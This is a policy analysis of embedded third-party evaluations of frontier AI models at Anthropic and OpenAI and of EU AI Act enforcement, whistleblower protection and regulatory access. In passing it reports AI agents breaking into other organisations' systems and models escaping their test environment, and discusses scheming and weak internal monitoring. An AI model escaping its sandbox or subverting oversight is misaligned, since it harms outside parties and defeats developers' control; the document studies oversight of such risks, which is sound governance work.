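Among the four risks that signatories must examine, loss of control has the strongest claim to embedded evaluation. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
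3. The model never attempted it while the company used it internally.
4. Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

An evaluator with access to the finished model can test the second claim and part of the fourth. Testing the first requires training records, and testing the third requires logs of what the company's agents did.

Biological risk and harmful manipulation depend more on what customers can do with the model. An evaluator can usually study them with a helpful-only version and the finished product, so working inside the company would add less. Cyberattack risk falls in between. Evaluators can study attacks by customers through ordinary pre-release testing, but to study attacks by the company's own agents, like the one on Hugging Face, they need to see the company's sandboxes and permissions. Embedded evaluation therefore supplements ordinary pre-release testing but does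 not replace it.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, the evaluators see that information and report their conclusions.

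Six METR employees work inside Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

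It is uncertain how narrow the redactions will be in practice. METR reports that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from its assessment of AI research at the company, published three weeks after the announcement. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns falls into that category. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate aim, but evidence about how fast a company's AI research is accelerating will often be information of this kind.

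### How withheld evidence affected METR's conclusions

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed in the report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

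Someone who read only Anthropic's public report could have reached the same conclusion as METR for a worse reason. The reason matters because a finding of low risk is more likely to hold for a more capable model if it rests on effective monitoring than if it rests on the current model's limited ability to do harm. METR could tell readers what the missing examples suggested, but readers still cannot judge the examples for themselves.

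In a second case, Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up the company's own research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" also fits 1.2, and only someone with the private report could point out that the narrower description was accurate.

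### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a first phase with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
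| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

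OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays to publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes earlier principles in which the company asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, read the models' raw chains-of-thought, and review selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each staff member. Transluce has editorial control over its report and will disclose what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

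Two of the restrictions are serious. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction keeps from the public much of what only an embedded evaluator can learn. As a partial remedy, the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

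Apollo Research has somewhat different terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company control what its staff reveal when no document exists to back them up. Apollo Research may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research calls such rights to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

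Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The programme's terms support this criticism, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. By the AI Office's definition, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an embedded evaluation, while Transluce's pilot is better described as an on-site review with selected materials. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027.

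Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make the models safer, but a team whose main job is to help the company's researchers is a poor choice to evaluate those models independently.

### What evaluators and researchers propose

Three sets of proposals appeared within two weeks in September 2026. One is the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, signed by more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Another is a paper from the research institute GovAI by Charnock and colleagues. Charnock was also the lead author of the January 2026 paper on access levels. The third is Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

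| | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum, 18 September | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties | No period specified | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process |
| Charnock and colleagues, 21 September | Equal to that of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers | Continuous | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions |
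| Apollo Research, 30 September | Whatever is necessary to verify or disprove the company's safety claims | Persistent | Public reports built around those claims |

The proposals agree on access more than on anything else. Charnock and colleagues add a useful rule for disputes, under which evaluators get any further information they request unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. Under Transluce's agreement, however, OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

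The forum's signatories would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved wider powers to redact. The signatories also want several evaluation organisations inside each company, free to report where their conclusions differ. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of evaluators but worse on depth.

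Continuous assessment suits companies whose systems change every week. Where it isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Even quarterly reports would be slow compared with the pace of releases, so evaluators need a way to raise urgent concerns between them. The paper proposes that evaluators go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they would take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. The company would also publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt.

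Apollo Research's design asks evaluators to verify or falsify each of the company's claims, such as the four above, so readers know exactly what the evidence supports. But evaluators may discover a problem that no claim covers, and Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to find such "unknown unknowns". An agreement can allow for both approaches by listing the claims and reserving some time for open-ended work.

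### Capture, cost and secrecy

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

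Part of this can be fixed. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and evaluators could accept a similar cooling-off period. Companies could also host several evaluation organisations and rotate individual staff. Money is less of a problem for METR than for many evaluators. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

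The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them. METR's critical October review shows that an evaluator without such powers can still publish unwelcome conclusions, but it doesn't show what would happen if a report threatened a major release. Until a law or regulator secures their access, embedded evaluators are more a source of information about a company than a check on it.

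Placing evaluators inside a company is expensive mainly because of the staff it requires. Apollo Research's pilot alone takes six people for four months, or two person-years. Teams the size of METR's at each of the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters had in mind would occupy 30 to 90 specialists, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from pre-release testing. Much of the company's work is similar to taking on new employees, because it has to vet the evaluators, give them laptops and assign someone to answer their questions. Incidents are expensive too. OpenAI said that the one involving Hugging Face temporarily slowed its model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

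Companies also worry that an embedded evaluator may learn secrets by overhearing a conversation or seeing a system outside the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues suggest permissions limited to the task, separate workrooms, company devices and checks on material that leaves the building. On-site work can be safer than remote access, because a key that never leaves the company's premises is harder to steal from an evaluator. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key for public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

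Some of these protections create problems. If a company monitors everything evaluators do on its laptops, it can read their tests, so here too the contract should separate security logs from test content. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish. Evaluators should refuse such a clause, since it amounts to a veto over publication.

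A more awkward objection is that evaluators' notes can end up in court. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedding is voluntary, only companies that let evaluators in take on this legal risk, which is an argument for making it standard across companies. In Europe, the next question is what the Code already requires.

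### Whether the Code can require it

The Code does not mention embedded evaluation, so a signatory that relies on ordinary pre-release testing does not break an express commitment. But signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, and a measure can be appropriate because it matches or even exceeds the state of the art. If embedded evaluation becomes the state of the art for assessing loss of control, a signatory that lets outsiders assess that risk only through an API will have to explain why API access is enough.

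A company could reasonably answer that Appendix 3.5 concerns model evaluations, and that inspecting staff permissions or old incident reports is not obviously an evaluation of a model. Evaluators have a stronger argument for examining monitoring. Appendix 3.3 commits signatories to testing their safety mitigations, and a monitor that watches AI agents inside the company is a mitigation if the case for safety depends on it. The flaw at Anthropic showed that such a monitor can be very hard to test properly from outside.

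An embedded team can also carry out the pre-release evaluation that the Code already calls for, if it meets the Code's requirements on qualifications and independence and tests the specific model for the relevant risk. A general report on the company's safety practices would not be enough.

The AI Office has begun to examine these issues. It will hold an online workshop in January 2027 and has invited proposals, from which it will select the participants. Its questions, which it calls illustrative, go to the heart of the disputes over the first agreements:

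- **Access.** What should evaluators see, depending on the scope? The examples include internal-only models, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.
- **Duration.** Should access be continuous, fixed-term or periodic, and how can the scope grow during an evaluation?
- **Publication.** What may evaluators publish about their terms, methods, findings and evidence, and about the access they received or were refused?
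- **Redaction and delay.** On what grounds may a provider redact or delay a report, and for how long? Should the report indicate what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions?

The office also asks who might grade embedded evaluators and whether they need cooling-off periods or rotation. It cites the forum's letter, the GovAI paper and Apollo Research's principles as examples, so proposals by evaluators and researchers will probably shape the discussion, which will also draw on providers' views.

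The workshop is meant to discuss "the current state of the art in conducting embedded evaluations". It is unclear from this wording whether embedding is itself the state of the art in assessing systemic risk, but any guidance that follows could make it harder for a signatory to dismiss the practice as experimental. The question about delay may matter most to evaluators, because the Code doesn't limit how long a company can hold back pre-release findings.

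### Models that never leave the company

Embedded evaluators are most useful for models the public cannot use, but it is disputed whether the Act covers those models. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope".

The main argument that the Act covers models used inside a company comes from Recital 97. The recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat internal use that is essential to such a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, as placing the model on the market. Using an AI agent to write much of the code for a commercial chatbot could qualify.

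Companies can reply that the Act excludes research, development and testing before a model goes on the market, and that most work inside an AI laboratory is research. Neither a recital nor the guidelines can create a duty that the articles do not contain. A model that only staff in California use also has a weak connection to the EU market.

The answer probably depends on what the company does with the model:

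| Use inside the company | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The company trains and tests a model, then abandons it | Outside the Act, as research and development |
| Staff use it to build, train or monitor a commercial product | Disputed, and dependent on whether that use is essential to the product |
| It runs in the background of a service sold in the EU | Very probably covered |
| It is an early version of a model that the company later sells in the EU | Covered at the latest from release, when the Model Report must also describe versions used internally |

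The Hugging Face incident shows how awkward the boundary is. OpenAI was testing its models, which looks like research, but the models harmed another company. Recital 97 refers to the rights of natural persons, so the legal answer might depend on whether the models accessed anyone's personal data, which has little to do with how dangerous the models were. California's SB 53 is clearer because it requires developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

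If a model falls outside the Act, the commitments on external evaluation do not apply to it, and outsiders can examine it only on terms the company accepts. An evaluator negotiating a placement inside the company should therefore ask for the access and publication clauses to cover internal-only models explicitly.

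## Reporting to the AI Office, and how it checks and tests

The AI Office learns about most external evaluations from the Model Report, which the company writes. If the report leaves doubts, the Commission can demand more information and can eventually appoint people to test the model.

### What the Model Report must disclose

Under Measure 7.3, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory describes the access and other resources it gave its external evaluators and its own evaluation teams, so the AI Office can compare the two. For example, the report should show if the internal team had access to model activations and six weeks for testing while the external evaluators had an API and two weeks.

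When the company submits its Model Report, it can either describe the external evaluators' access itself or arrange for the evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office. The evaluators' own account is more useful to the office because the company hasn't edited it. If the company writes the description, Measure 7.3 doesn't entitle the evaluators to see it, so the contract should require the company to show it to them before submitting it.

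Under Measure 7.4, the company also explains why it chose its evaluators, using the Code's qualification criteria. If it had none, it must show that one of the two exemptions applied. The public gets much less:

| | Model Report for the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' access and resources | Required, from the company or the evaluators | Not mentioned |
| Choice of evaluator, or reason for having none | Required | Not mentioned |
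| Evaluators' own reports | Any available, within the limits of confidentiality | Not mentioned |
| Test results | All that are relevant to understanding the risks, with samples | A high-level description |
| Removals | Only where national security law requires them | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| When it is due | By release, with a possible delay of 15 business days | No date, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

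Even an unredacted Model Report can omit an evaluator's own report, because disclosure under Measure 7.4 is subject to existing confidentiality obligations. But a company can waive its own confidentiality, so a contract it drafted is a poor reason to withhold a critical report from the regulator. Protecting the evaluator's secrets, such as its test questions, is a better reason. In either case, the company must still describe the results.

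The samples consist of at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company that has no permission to store an external evaluator's test data can't supply them alone, so the two sides need to agree on who will. Five samples also have a 59% chance of missing a broken tool that spoiled 10% of the attempts. With 30 samples, the chance falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it often should for an external evaluation.

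### How an evaluator can contact the AI Office itself

An evaluator may think the company has misdescribed the access it gave or ignored the evaluator's findings. The AI Office has several channels for reports, but none is designed for evaluation organisations.

| Channel | Who can use it | Use to an external evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Information sent alongside the Model Report | Evaluators whose company has arranged it | Good for describing access, but depends on the company |
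| Whistleblower Tool | People professionally connected to a provider | The best fit for an evaluator's staff |
| Complaint Tool | People and organisations with a complaint about an AI system | Poor, since the complaint would concern a model |
| Complaints under Article 89(2) | Companies that build products on the model | None, unless the evaluator is also such a company |

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says that people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. They should get feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists risk assessment and mitigation among the possible subjects of complaints under Article 89(2), so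 a company that relies on a badly tested model could complain even if the evaluator can't.

An organisation can also write to the AI Office directly, which is often the most practical choice when its contract lets it speak freely to the office. The whistleblower route matters most when the contract forbids this or is unclear.

### Whether whistleblower law protects an outside contractor

Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive covers reports made since 2 August 2026. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report an infringement before that date had no legal protection against retaliation by their employer.

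The Directive protects not only a company's employees but also others who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor or supplier. It therefore probably covers a tester at an organisation that a company hired for an evaluation.

A confidentiality agreement doesn't remove this protection. Under Article 21 of the Directive, people who report properly don't violate a restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 24 prevents a contract from waiving that right. The ban on retaliation covers blacklisting and early cancellation of a contract for services. The tester should still send only what is necessary. That probably includes an email showing that the company withheld a version of the model, but not a full copy of its training documents.

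The protection applies to breaches of EU law, but its limits are uncertain. The Code is voluntary, so a tester who reports only that the company gave them five days instead of 20 has described a departure from the Code that may not infringe the Act. It would be safer to explain why the short test made the company's risk assessment inadequate under Article 55. A dangerous finding isn't necessarily a breach either, if the company assessed it properly and responded.

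It is also unclear how far the Directive protects unpaid evaluators and academics who get free access after release. They learn about the model through their work, but they may not be the company's contractors or suppliers. The Directive's list of protected people is not exhaustive, so a court could include them. An evaluation organisation has weaker protection than its staff, because the Directive treats individuals as the people who report and extends protection to connected organisations only "where relevant".

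Location is a bigger problem, because the Directive works through the national laws of EU member states and many leading evaluators are in the United States or Britain. EU courts may not be able to easily help a tester in California whose contract is under Californian law. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, founder of an AI whistleblower initiative, drew a comparison with US regulators, which accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

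Going public is riskier still, because the Directive protects public disclosure mainly when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. A report to an EU institution counts in much the same way as one to a national authority, so a tester may be protected in going public if the AI Office takes no action for three months, but this has not yet been tested under the rules for the Whistleblower Tool. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had asked for a channel with clear rules on public disclosure and trade secrets. Until those rules are clearer, a tester should get legal advice before publishing anything confidential.

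### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers over model providers follow a rough order, though it doesn't have to use every step:

1. The AI Office talks to the company. Its FAQ, on the European Commission's website, calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice".
2. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents or other information. The request gives its purpose and a deadline.
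3. Under Article 92, the AI Office evaluates the model, after consulting the AI Board, if the answers are insufficient or it wants to investigate systemic risks.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply or reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company.

A company can be fined if it intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, gives a false or incomplete answer, refuses to give access for an evaluation, or fails to take required measures. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

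Sources disagree on whether a company can be fined for ignoring a first information request, so a company would be unwise to assume it can't be. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one that carries a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes fines for any failure to respond, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also treats a refusal as enough for a fine.

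The Commission's power to question staff is uncertain too. Orrick (2024), a law firm, pointed out that the Act doesn't directly empower the Commission to interview or inspect model providers, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and services. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. The Commission can ask for an interview, but it is less clear that it can fine a provider if its engineer refuses.

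### What the 2026 implementing regulation fixes

Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*). This wording left open whether a company could offer only an API. During the consultation on the detailed rules, Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that evaluators with only API access miss systemic risks, and gave METR's limited access to OpenAI's o3 as an example.

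The final rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), leave little room for that argument. They date from 20 July 2026 and took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for:

- access through an API, or internal access
- source code and model weights (the parameters)
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running
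- every level of access that the company's employees have

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand model weights just because they are on the list. But the company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. In the earlier example of 2,000 hours of hacking tasks, it could require enough capacity to run 100 attempts at once and finish in 20 hours. It can also require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's access where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. By contrast, an external evaluator under the Code has to rely on the company's promise not to store or analyse its tests.

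The regulation doesn't set a fixed deadline for access or a minimum length for an evaluation. The Commission sets a time limit in each decision, and the company must provide access "without undue delay". The company can ask for an extension before the time runs out, but must give reasons. The regulation has no equivalent to the Code's 20 business days, probably because the Commission controls the timetable and doesn't need protection from a company's launch date.

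The Commission normally selects the experts who test models for it through a public call and may keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. To judge independence, it considers shared owners, managers, staff and resources, and any contracts with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission would lose many of the people who know the leading models best, including those at METR and Apollo Research.

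The company can object to an expert if it gives reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if those reasons "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The regulation doesn't pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

**How a case reaches a fine.** Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The March 2026 draft allowed 14 days, according to Bertuzzi (2026). The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and requests for information or access restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures without first completing these steps, including keeping a model off the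 market.

### Who keeps the secrets

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Appointed experts accept the same duties, and are also bound by the professional secrecy required of EU officials, which continues after their work ends.

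These duties weaken a company's case for withholding confidential information from the AI Office. They also mean that an expert who tests a model for the Commission may have the deepest access of anyone outside the company but the least freedom to publish. The regulation doesn't give experts a right to publish their findings or require the Commission to publish them.

Evaluators should also protect their own secrets, because anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings accepts that the accused company may get access to them. For example, an evaluator might send the AI Office 200 hacking tasks to prove that a company's scores are misleading. Normally, only named outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted documents, and they may not pass them on to the company. But if the Commission asks the evaluator to mark what is confidential and explain why, and the evaluator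 doesn't reply, the Commission may treat the tasks as not confidential. The evaluator should therefore send a version without the tasks alongside the full one, and answer such requests on time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that in May OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model while the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

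The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators and how they respond to outside safety recommendations. The other subjects were security against theft and monitoring models after release.

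Virkkunen said that the safety requests didn't go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The absence of a request therefore doesn't mean that the AI Office is satisfied with a provider or isn't looking at it. The total of more than 30 companies in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) refers to separate requests about copyright, according to Euractiv.

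*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. There is also a dispute over whether the duties cover models still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that they apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

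Soares also says that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If a company doesn't report an incident that affected outsiders, the AI Office can't safely assume that the company will disclose the weak points of an external evaluation without being asked.

The AI Office has few people to do the checking. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, and Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Even if all 38 joined the safety staff, the total would be 78, below the 100 that the Code's chairs recommended for the safety unit alone. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. It is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications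 and independence, according to the European Commission.

### Five days of black-box access

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company with a turnover of €2 billion, has signed the Code. It releases a new flagship model on Monday 1 March 2027. An external evaluator tested the model for cyberattack risk from 15 to 19 February, through an API, with all safety measures on and no access to the model's reasoning. Larkfield's own team had 30 business days for testing and access to a helpful-only version.

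The evaluator gave the model 100 hacking tasks. The model solved 22 and refused 35. It could have scored anywhere from 22% to 57% if it had attempted the tasks it refused, and Larkfield treats 40% as dangerous. In the Model Report, the company calls the result "consistent with internal testing" and concludes that the risk is acceptable.

The AI Office could begin with these questions:

1. Which version did the evaluator have, on which dates, and with what usage limits?
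2. Why did the internal team need a helpful-only version if the external evaluator didn't?
3. Did the evaluator ask for more time or access, and what did Larkfield reply?
4. Which tasks did the model refuse, and how did the helpful-only version do on them?
5. How did the uncertainty in the external result affect the decision to release the model?

The office may already have some of this information, but a formal request under Article 91 has the advantage that the Act clearly provides for fines for misleading answers. It is less clear that a misleading passage in a Model Report counts as such an answer. The office should also ask the evaluator, whose emails may show that it requested 20 days.

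Some of Larkfield's possible answers are much better than others:

| Larkfield's answer | How strong it is |
|---|---|
| The model is similarly safe or safer than an older one | Decisive if true, since the company then needed no external evaluation, but unlikely for a new flagship |
| The evaluator reused tests from the previous model | Could explain five days, but not the lack of a helpful-only version |
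| A simpler test conclusively ruled out the risk | Good in principle, but a range of 22% to 57% rules out very little |
| Deeper access was a security risk | Weak, because the Code calls for security measures and the company already had the version |
| The evaluator assured us that five days were enough | Useful evidence, but the Code lets companies rely on such assurances only for staffing |
| We couldn't find anyone available for longer | Weak, because the exemption covers a failure to appoint an evaluator, and Larkfield appointed one |
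| We had announced the launch date | No defence |

If the answers don't settle the matter, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission could appoint a cybersecurity expert and order Larkfield to provide the helpful-only version, the raw chain-of-thought and fine-tuning access by a fixed date. If the expert found that the model solves 50 of the 100 tasks, the Commission could require stronger safeguards. If it also suspected an infringement, it could begin proceedings that may end in a fine. If the Commission sent preliminary findings on 7 June, Larkfield would have until at least 28 June to reply.

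To impose a fine of up to €60 million, the Commission would have to show that Larkfield infringed the Act, for example because its evaluation fell short of the state of the art or it failed to assess the risk properly. The missing 15 days would not be enough on their own. By departing from the Code, Larkfield lost its easiest way to show that it complied. It might still persuade the Commission that it met Article 55 if its internal tests had already found the 50% score and it had added effective safeguards. The five-day evaluation would be much harder to defend if the internal team had also missed the score, because a proper external test might have caught the mistake.

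### If Larkfield had not signed

A provider that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to give the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's form, so the office might learn about the five days only by asking, which it has the right to do. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the office, as the European Commission explains, and for systemic-risk models this includes test results and, where applicable, a detailed description of external adversarial testing.

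A signatory that gave external evaluators five days of black-box access would be providing less than it promised. A non-signatory made no promise about external evaluators, so it could present the same five days as an addition to thorough internal testing, and Recital 114 would support that argument.

The AI Office seems unlikely to accept that argument easily. On its page about evaluators' qualifications, the European Commission calls their involvement "a key element" of assessing and reducing systemic risks, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b). The article's wording does not go that far, and a court might disagree with the Commission. But the Commission's description shows what the office will expect when a non-signatory has to explain its alternative.

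| | Larkfield as a signatory | Larkfield as a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Why did you depart from the Code? | How do your own methods meet Article 55? |
| Best evidence | An exemption, or a reason why this test needed less | Internal tests at least as rigorous as the Code's, and a gap analysis |
| The 20-day figure | A benchmark it agreed to | A benchmark the office can use for comparison |
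| Evaluation under Article 92 | Possible | Possible, on the same terms |
| Maximum fine | €60 million | €60 million |

The Commission takes account of commitments made under codes of practice when it sets a fine. This may help a signatory that kept most of its commitments and fell short on one. It would help Larkfield less if the emails showed that the evaluator had asked for 20 days and the company had refused in order to protect its launch date.
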